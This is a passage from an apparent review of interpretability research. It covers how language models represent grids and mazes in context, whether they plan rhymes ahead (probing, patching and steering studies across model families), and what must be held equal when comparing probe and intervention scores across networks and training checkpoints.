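Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied both the activations and the answers of four open-weight models. They assigned an unrelated word to each cell of a grid and gave the models a random walk as a list of words. As the walk got longer, the activations for these words began to mirror the grid. The researchers measured this with normalised Dirichlet energy,

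Σ *A_ij* ‖*h_i* − *h_j*‖² / Σ ‖*h_i* − *h_j*‖²,

where *h_i* is the average activation for word *i* and *A_ij* is 1 for neighbouring cells and 0 for others. A low value means that neighbours have similar activations compared with other pairs.

The models then had to infer a rule from examples, such as "name the word two cells below", and apply it to a new word. They reached about 40 per cent accuracy on four-by-four grids and generally did worse on larger ones. Some models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, so failure to infer the rule cannot explain all of their errors. The activations for the same words also matched the grid's layout less closely in the examples than in the walk.

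Lepori and colleagues call these representations largely *inert*, meaning they are decodable but play no causal role in the answer. They also tested leading reasoning models whose weights are not public. These models had some success but were unreliable, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had formed an internal map because they had access only to the outputs.

A model can get better at using the same kind of map without the map becoming easier to decode. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put worked examples before the question. Each example had its own random walk and assigned the words to different cells, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, but in the Qwen3 models a linear probe identified neighbouring words about equally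 well with and without the examples.

To measure use, the researchers erased the map from the activations for the walk:

*h* ← *h* − Π(*h* − *h̄*).

Here *h̄* is the average activation over all the words, and Π keeps only the part that lies in the few dimensions the probe reads. Some information about the grid remained outside those dimensions, so the researchers retrained the probe and repeated the edit. As a control, they erased the same number of random dimensions. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt included worked examples.

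The control does not rule out the possibility that the erasure also damaged other information the task needs. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts, such as eliminating candidate answers, also contributed to the higher accuracy. The same erasure would still be a useful test for GPT-OSS-20B. Researchers could remove the goal's position across all layers and compare the damage with that from removing random dimensions.

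### Evidence from outputs alone

Researchers usually cannot examine the activations of commercial models. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mazes either as lists of connected cells, the format used for the small maze transformers, or as grids of characters. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86 per cent of five-by-five mazes from lists but only 34 per cent from character grids. Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the list mazes with a plain prompt, but 78 per cent when told to reason first. GPT-5-mini did about equally well with both formats.

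Li, Zhu and colleagues conclude that language models do not develop robust spatial world models, but they acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and that the models may represent space internally. A model that misreads the characters would fail even if it could build an accurate map from a list. GPT-OSS-20B chose mostly optimal moves on character grids, so the difference between formats does not mean that language models in general cannot use them. Its task was easier in one respect, because the researchers scored each move separately, while a single wrong step ruins a complete path.

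Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied how agents lose track of a changing world. Their agent writes down its estimate of the current state, uses it to choose an action, and updates it after each observation. Song and Cai compared these estimates with the true state in three simulated tasks. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, an agent built on Claude-Haiku-4.5 always succeeded when it had to track 5 rooms, containers and items, and always failed with 20 or more.

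Near the point where success collapsed, the written state usually became inaccurate before the agent tried an invalid action. Song and Cai counted the state as lost when its average agreement with the truth over several steps fell below half. This happened before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 per cent of the failed runs they analysed, and at the same step in nearly all the others. The median lead was two steps.

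The order resembles the taxi model's, where losing the position leads to illegal turns, but the written record is an output and does not show what the activations contain. Its advantage over a probe's reading is that it is, by design, an input to the agent's next decision. The timing may exaggerate the role of errors in the record, because the analysis includes only failed runs in which both events occurred and omits those in which the agent lost the state but never tried an invalid action. Correcting the record at every step would show how many failures these errors cause, as supplying the true position did for the taxi model.

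## Planning ahead for a rhyme in language models of different sizes

The first line of a rhyming couplet sets the sound on which the second must end. As Anthropic notes in an account of its research, a language model has to write a second line that both rhymes and makes sense. The model could improvise, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose a rhyming word in advance and write towards it. If it plans ahead, its activations should contain a trace of the chosen word before the line begins, and changing that trace should change the line. Nobody has yet made such an edit in the language-model agent on the grid, but several groups have made it in models that write couplets.

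Predicting a later word from a model's activations would not be enough to show that the model plans. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes on the prompt's activations could predict features of the coming response, such as which animal a story would be about, and treats this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model needs no plan.

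They instead require both *forward planning* and *backward planning*. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word. Suppose a model represents "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and this makes it write "Austin" two words later. This is only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" before the answer whatever the capital was. This definition of planning is weaker than the one Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban, since the model does not have to evaluate its plan.

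### A rabbit chosen before the line begins

The best-known example comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to split the model's computation into separate features, much as the sparse autoencoder did for the maze models. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is evidence of backward planning because the middle of the line changed along with its end, from "like a starving", which prepares for an animal,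 to "a powerful", which does not.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that even an injected word unrelated to the poem appeared in the new line in 70 per cent of 25 poems. In the position test, the edit worked only at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Maar and colleagues add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, which outsiders cannot check. Later studies therefore used models with public weights.

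### Reading the rhyme at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. They had each model complete the same 1,200 first lines, then trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word the model had written. They tested the probes on the other 200.

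The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. On couplets, probes at the line break did far better than this baseline, and in the largest models they also clearly beat probes at the opening words of the second line.

To compare sizes, Ma and Rui subtracted the probe's accuracy at the first token of the second line from its accuracy at the line break. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in every model up to 8 billion weights and clearly positive in the largest. Ma and Rui conclude that the signal grows with size in all three families, but only Gemma-3 shows a steady rise. They used the layer with the widest gap in each model, which slightly favours large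 models because they have more layers to choose from.

Ordinary text is a weak baseline because it rarely contains a word that determines the sound of another word eight tokens later. In a couplet, a reader who knows that the first line ends in "fright" has a fair chance of guessing "night". A better baseline would predict the model's last word from the last word of the first line alone. Its accuracy probably rises with model size, since Maar and colleagues found that larger models rhyme more consistently. Part of the growth in probe accuracy may therefore come from more regular rhyming, much as the Sokoban agent's moves became easier to predict as it improved.

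Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the line break may collect the sound of the preceding word through attention without any later computation using it.

### Copying a rhyme from one poem to another

To test whether the model uses the rhyme information in its activations, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activation at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and let the model write the next line. They counted the patch as successful if that line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They sampled 20 lines for each pair.

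In Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion weights, patching the last word of the first line worked well in early layers and stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the line break began to work, and its success rate peaked at 63 per cent in layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. In the other models, patching the line break hardly ever worked at any layer.

They also patched every layer at once, with these results for some of the models:

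| Model | Success when patching the last word | Success when patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The test used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across them. This variation is still much too small to explain the difference from the other models.

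As controls, the researchers replaced the activation at the last word with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence, and the target rhyme almost never appeared. These controls do not cover the line break, but a second method supports the result there. Ma and Rui computed the average difference between activations for two rhymes, using ten families of rhymes, and added it at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, adding it between layers 30 and 40 produced the intended rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time. The method had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

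The researchers also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced, recorded the outputs of five attention heads at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise unedited run. The rhyme changed in 57 per cent of samples, which was nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. In a simpler version of the test, the three heads that attend most strongly to the last word had almost no effect without the other two.

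### What a failed patch rules out

Most of the models still used the original rhyme after Ma and Rui patched every layer. In Othello-GPT, later layers restored edited discs, but here later layers cannot have restored the original rhyme at the line break, because they were patched too.

They could do so because every token in the second line can also attend directly to the last word of the first. After the patch, the line break carries one rhyme and the last word carries another, and a model may follow the last word when they conflict. In an ordinary poem the two agree, and both may contribute. Maar and colleagues suggest that some information flows around the line break even in the models where editing it works. One could test whether Qwen3-32B can use the copy at the line break by blocking attention from the second line to the last word of the first and checking whether the model still rhymes.

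A model could also hold its plan at the last word. The high success rates there do not show this, because replacing the activation in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, and a model that improvises would also attend to the new word and rhyme with it. In the smallest Qwen3 model, neither patch worked, perhaps because it rarely manages to rhyme.

A successful patch at the line break is also limited evidence, because Ma and Rui scored only whether the line ended on the copied rhyme. The patch shows where the model stores the rhyme, but not whether the model has already selected a word or is shaping the line to lead to one. Gemma-3-27B might, for example, store the sound "-ear" at the line break and use it only at the end of the line, which would be forward planning without backward planning.

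Like Gemma-3-27B, the open model Gemma2 9B uses the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there when they tested it among 23 models. Size alone therefore cannot explain the handoff, since a model with 9 billion weights shows it and one with 70 billion does not. Nobody has identified which feature of the Gemma models' design or training is responsible.

### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

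Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. If the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" in order to end on "trick", it should choose a word with that rhyme unusually often, even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When the researchers steered the model towards a different rhyme by editing the last word of the first line, the rest of the second line predicted the new rhyme about as strongly. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least one billion weights.

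Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, they traced a circuit that retrieves the rhyme sound late. Partway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active, and attention then copies the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

They also suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. To see whether the words before the rhyme had changed to fit it, the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again. The model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the line it had written under steering. They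 interpret this as evidence that the models lack strong backward planning.

This test may miss weak adaptation, because a model that is still being pushed towards a rhyme can find one after almost any words. The two studies may also measure preparation over different distances. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3-14B that promoted a particular word shortly before the model wrote it, such as "night" ahead of the phrase "in the night". Preparation over such a short distance would raise Maar and colleagues' score even if the model had no plan when the line began. Deleting the last two, three or four words instead of one would show how early the rhyme begins to affect the line.

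Work on very small models also suggests that they choose rhymes late. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only when that word was due, so the researchers call this improvisation. In the same model, Jacopin injected a feature for the word "around" at each token of a prompt that stopped just before the rhyme. The probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46 per cent, but only when the feature was injected at the final token. In later experiments, Jacopin found that the same edit had no effect at the line break.

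Jacopin also reports that six other methods, including patching and steering with average differences, failed to change the rhyme in this model, and concludes that these methods could not detect planning. That failure does not generalise, since Maar and colleagues changed rhymes using average differences in every model they tested.

### One word ahead

Shorter plans are easier to find than plans for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice of "a" or "an" depends on the noun that follows. When the noun required "a", all the models usually chose it. When it required "an", the two smallest models still always chose "a", the middle sizes improved gradually with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was reliably correct.

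Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models therefore seem to have part of the mechanism but activate it too weakly.

A sceptic could reply that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen found similar features when models chose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1", where that explanation is less plausible.

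How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined what models encode before they begin to write. Models trained on an artificial grammar encoded mostly the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded comparatively more about later steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) studied models that reason in text. On tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, the exact answer became readable only about one step before the reasoning ended.

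### When planning appears in training

Comparing finished models of different sizes does not show when planning develops during a model's training. Pythia and OLMo are families of language models with public checkpoints from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. No published study appears to track planning across either family's checkpoints.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, used Pythia to compare model sizes. They measured how much worse a model performs under myopic training, the method that Rofin and colleagues also used. The difference was small for models like GPT-2 but no longer negligible for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. However, this measure covers every kind of preparation for later tokens, most of which need not involve choosing a later word.

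The closest evidence on when planning develops during training comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in both versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, so models probably learn to encode the rhyme there during pretraining. Nainani and colleagues found that the untuned Gemma-2-2B also planned on programming problems, but less successfully than the tuned version.

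A checkpoint study would have to separate learning to plan from learning to rhyme, because a patch cannot redirect rhymes in a model that does not yet rhyme. Researchers could divide the patch's success rate by the rate at which the unedited checkpoint rhymes. They would also need a model with public checkpoints whose finished version uses the line break to plan its rhymes. So far, the only open models known to do this clearly are the two from the Gemma family.

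## What must be equal before two scores are compared

A patch may fail to redirect a model's rhymes because the model seldom rhymes at all. Scores on other indicators are similarly ambiguous, because they depend on the network but also on the variable the researcher looks for, the flexibility of the readout, the layer, the threshold, the test inputs and the random seed of the training run. If two measurements differ in any of these as well as in the network, we cannot attribute the gap between their scores to the network alone.

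### Variable, layer, threshold and inputs

Two researchers studying the same thing can measure different variables. A 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube has 24 coloured squares. If a probe identifies each square correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it identifies all 24 correctly only 29 per cent of the time. One researcher could therefore report 95 per cent and the other 29 per cent for the same activations.

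Many studies report the score at the best layer, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. Suppose every layer of two networks represents a fact equally well, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 12 layers will exceed the true score by about 3.3 points, and the best of 48 by about 4.5. Choosing the layer on one set of inputs and reporting its score on another removes this advantage.

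A threshold can shift when a capacity seems to emerge, as it did for the taxi model's position code. It can also exaggerate how much a network's parts change. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced which attention heads help the language model OLMo-7B recall facts at 40 points in its training. They counted a head as serving a relation, such as official languages, if it contributed to more than a tenth of the answer tokens. A head that missed this threshold could still count as specific to a single fact.

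Hakimi and colleagues tested 14 official languages. If every answer is one token long, a head that contributes to one answer scores 0.07 and counts as fact-specific, while a head that contributes to two scores 0.14 and counts as serving the relation. A change in whether a head contributes to a single answer can therefore change its classification. Some of the high turnover they found among fact-specific heads may come from such small changes.

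Test inputs must match too. Beckmann and colleagues measured each taxi model's position code on rides like those it had trained on, so the shortest-path model was tested on direct routes and the random-walk model on wandering ones. This difference could explain part of the gap between their decoding scores. Testing both models on both kinds of ride would show how much.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

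A flexible probe can score well by memorising answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Suppose a probe learns to label words by part of speech. For the control task, the researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "the" might always be a verb and "dog" always a preposition. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

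*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible labels:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Two-layer network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two-layer network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

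The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because it can identify individual words more easily there.

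The control score depends on how clearly the activations identify each word, as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised network. A network that distinguishes words less clearly could therefore look more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that fixed random labels may also make the control task too simple, because they remove the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb.

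A control task works only if the same items appear in the training and test data. The street-probing test on the taxi model also used shuffled answers, but it scored the probe on intersections left out of the fitting, where no probe could have predicted those answers better than chance, however flexible it was. The low score on the shuffled answers therefore confirms the chance level, while holding out intersections is what protects against memorising.

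### A readout that can find any algorithm

Interventions have the same problem if the researcher trains the readout that guides them. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by checking whether edits to the network have the same effects as edits to the algorithm. For example, the sentence "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a mango to" should end in "Ann". An algorithm could store whether the giver was named first or second, and then output the other name.

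To look for that stored variable, a researcher runs the network on two sentences, with activations *h₁* and *h₂*. An invertible function φ, the alignment map, converts each activation into new coordinates. The researcher replaces some of the first sentence's coordinates with the second's and converts the result back:

*h′* = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(*h₁*), φ(*h₂*))).

If the coordinates hold the variable, the network should now complete the first sentence as if the giver had the same position as in the second. Training adjusts φ to maximize how often this happens, and the score is the success rate on new pairs.

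*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test is uninformative if φ can be any invertible function, because every algorithm for a task then passes perfectly in every network that solves the task. The result holds under fairly mild conditions, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. φ can then act like a lookup table that recognises each input and supplies whatever activation produces the required answer.

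The experiments went further than the theorem by showing that flexible maps can also succeed in networks that cannot do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the name-completion algorithm on a Pythia language model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training. With an eight-layer network as φ, the score was almost perfect at every checkpoint, even before training, when the model's weights were random. With a linear φ, the score roughly followed the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end of training. The choice of φ therefore determines whether the algorithm seems to emerge during training or to be present from the start.

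The choice between a linear and a flexible map can also create or remove a difference in scores between layers. In a small network that classified whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both "same" or both "different"), linear maps scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps scored almost perfectly at all three.

One reply is that a map found this way may fail on new cases. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map scored poorly on the test names. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will generalise.

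In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem for a minimal sense of "implement", in which every such network implements every such algorithm. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general rule about sameness, we should expect her to manage pairs of arrows as well. A map tailored to the original inputs gives no reason to expect this. Researchers can test indicators in the same way, by fitting the readout on some inputs and checking its predictions on a different kind.

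### Linear readouts can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear functions does not fully solve the problem, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. A linear map can still combine a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

Suppose an English model's activation has two numbers. The first is −2 for a masculine subject and +2 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. The second determines the verb, which is "are" when the number is positive and "is" when it is negative. "The man" produces (−2, −1) and "the woman" produces (2, −1), so the model correctly writes "is" after both.

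Now suppose the map treats the diagonal direction (1, 1) as the variable. The two activations differ by (4, 0), of which (2, 2) lies along the diagonal. Adding (2, 2) to the man's activation gives (0, 1), and the model writes "are". Subtracting it from the woman's gives (0, −3), and the model writes "is". The swaps wrongly suggest that the model follows a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

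Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map for this imaginary rule in a real Pythia model. They also found one for a rule that researchers had seriously proposed, in which Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. The map they trained picked out a plane. Additions with and without a carry separated along one diagonal of this plane, and movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly relied on the supposed variable.

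Deleting random planes left accuracy at 99.12 per cent, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the plane may contribute a little. The researchers also caution that models can compensate for deleted parts. Still, the experiment shows why a successful edit should be paired with a deletion that does damage. The taxi model's goal compass passes both tests. Teleportation has a different safeguard, because Beckmann and colleagues computed its directions by averaging activations rather than training them to produce the desired move.

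### Retraining the probe or keeping it fixed

Comparing checkpoints also requires choosing whether to reuse one probe or retrain it at each checkpoint. Suppose that at one checkpoint the activations for place A lie around (4, 1) and those for place B around (1, 4), and that by a later checkpoint the two clusters have swapped positions. A probe fitted at the first checkpoint gets every case wrong at the second, but gets every case right if it is retrained there.

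A probe retrained at each checkpoint measures whether the information is present, while a fixed probe measures whether it keeps the same form. If only the fixed probe fails, the network has reorganised the information. If both fail, the network may have lost it. A probe fitted on the finished network and applied to earlier checkpoints shows when the final form appeared, which could be much later than when the information first appeared.

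Both tests can miss changes in form if the researcher uses only one kind of input. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) reports that the directions for a concept in different contexts can become more and then less alike during training. The error of a probe trained in one context and tested in another changed with their similarity. Researchers should therefore also test retrained probes in a context they were not fitted on.

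Retraining the probe doesn't make two scores comparable when the correct labels change. An early Sokoban agent might move past a box that the finished agent pushes right, so the same square on the same board has two different labels. The highest possible score changes too. If an early agent samples its moves and the most likely one has a probability of 40 per cent, nobody can predict its next move more than 40 per cent of the time, even with complete knowledge of its activations. The limit rises to 95 per cent if a later agent gives its most likely move that probability.

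Dividing by the highest possible score, as in the headroom calculation for Othello, would partly correct for this. Researchers could also score every checkpoint against one fixed answer, such as the finished agent's route. This would show when a network begins to represent the good route, but a checkpoint with a clear plan for a bad route would score poorly. Reporting scores against both the fixed and the changing target would be more informative than reporting either alone.

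### Matching features between checkpoints

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but separate autoencoders for two checkpoints produce separate lists, with no indication of which features correspond. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used *crosscoders*, which learn one list for several checkpoints together. If *x_c* is the activation at checkpoint *c*, the crosscoder computes

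*f* = ReLU(Σ *W_c* *x_c* + *b*),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation from the shared features *f* with a separate set of weights. The same feature can thus have a different direction at each checkpoint.

To find out when a feature matters, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one. They divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all of them. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, they compared checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

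| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed stable. The features it relied on kept changing, so equal accuracy at two checkpoints does not mean the model works the same way at both.

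Because these numbers are shares, a feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others gets a share of 1. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The shares also don't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so a feature that first helps the model choose the right verb and later hinders it could appear stable. Reporting the signed effects beside the shares would reveal both cases.

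Hakimi and colleagues instead matched parts of the network, comparing the heads in each role at a given snapshot with those in the finished model. Their overlap score is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The score is therefore lower when a role gains heads as well as when its heads are replaced. The number of fact-specific heads rose from 11 to 99, so the first overlap could not have exceeded 11 per cent even if every early head had kept its role. Growth cannot explain why the overlap was still only about 20 per cent at the last snapshot before the finished model. However, more than two thirds of the training took place after that snapshot.

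Any matching method can also give more than one answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several alignments may exist between the same detailed model and the same simplified one. A claim that two checkpoints share a mechanism is therefore more convincing if different matching methods agree.

### Does the order repeat in other runs?

Most studies of when a capacity appears during training follow a single run. Hakimi and colleagues analysed one run of OLMo-7B, and Bayazit and colleagues analysed one run from each of three model families. Bayazit and colleagues also report results for three random seeds, but these appear to be repeated fits of the crosscoder to the same checkpoints. They show that the measurement is stable, but they don't show that another network would develop in the same way.

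The five addition networks and the fifty language-model runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared give some reason to expect a similar order in new runs, but neither covers localisation, goal direction or planning. Five new runs would be a useful start for testing the taxi model's order, in which the compass develops before localisation. If both orders were equally likely in every run, all five would match the original only one time in 32.

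Researchers also need to say how they combine scores from several runs. For the small network that compared pairs of objects, Sutter, Minder and colleagues report both the highest score over ten seeds and the average. The highest score is suitable for testing whether a good alignment exists at all. But comparing it with a single run of another network would be unfair, because the best of ten runs has an advantage over one run, just as the best of 48 layers has an advantage over the best of 12.

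### Does a better world model improve later training?

An indicator would be more useful if it predicted something researchers had not yet measured. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested whether networks with a better internal representation of a Rubik's Cube gain more from later training. They used the 2×2×2 cube, which has about 3.67 million states, all within 11 moves of the solution.

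Their eight-layer transformers received a scrambled cube and learned to output the shortest solution. The data never showed the cube's state between moves, so a network had to work it out. The researchers compared three ways of training, with five seeds for each:

- Standard training taught the network only to predict the moves.
- Pretraining first taught it to report the colours of all 24 squares after random moves, and then to predict solutions.
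- Joint training taught it both at once.

Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from the two kinds of network that had learned to report colours than from networks that had not. The researchers then edited the activations to represent a different cube, equally far from its solution but sharing no good next move with the original. In 36,440 test cases, the networks that had learned to report colours also chose a good move for the substituted cube more often.

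Reporting the colours through a linear readout is nearly the same task as probing for them, so a higher probe score mainly confirms that the training worked. The edits used the probes' directions, at a strength chosen so that the probes' output matched the new colours. More accurate probes make more accurate edits, so the higher success rate may partly reflect better probes rather than a model that relies more on the cube's state.

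For the main experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained each kind of network on half of about 3.56 million cubes and used the other half for reinforcement learning. A network made eight attempts at each cube and received a reward of 1 for each success. The researchers tested the networks on 114,606 held-out cubes, allowing three more moves than the shortest solution. Reinforcement learning helped more than continuing the original training on the same cubes, especially for cubes far from their solution. The networks that had learned to report colours gained more from reinforcement learning than the standard ones, and pretraining worked better than joint training.

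The experiment supports teaching a network to track the state before reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that the probe score predicts the gain, because the researchers varied the training method and not the score. The pretrained networks also received extra data and training.

The higher starting accuracy of these networks could explain their larger gains, even if the representation played no special role. This kind of reinforcement learning compares eight attempts at the same cube, so it learns nothing when all eight fail. A network that solves hard cubes 1 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in eight attempts on about 8 per cent of them, compared with 57 per cent for a network that solves them 10 per cent of the time.

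A better test would start from networks that solve the same number of cubes but differ in their probe scores, and check whether the higher-scoring ones improve more. The existing runs allow a rough version of this test, which would compare the five seeds of one training method to see whether those with better probe scores improved more. Gupta and colleagues describe the study as work in progress and note that it covers one model and one task.

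### What a comparison should report

- The exact variable, and whether its correct values are the same for every network or checkpoint.
- The floor and the highest possible score for each network on the inputs used.
- The type and size of the readout, and its score on a control task or on items left out of the fitting.
- Scores at all layers, with the best layer chosen on separate inputs.
- Results at several thresholds, or the average without one.
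- Results for all networks on the same inputs, including inputs unlike their training data.
- For checkpoints, the scores of both fixed and retrained probes.
- The effects of editing the representation and of deleting it, each beside a random control.
- The number of training runs, every run's score, and the amount of training each network received.
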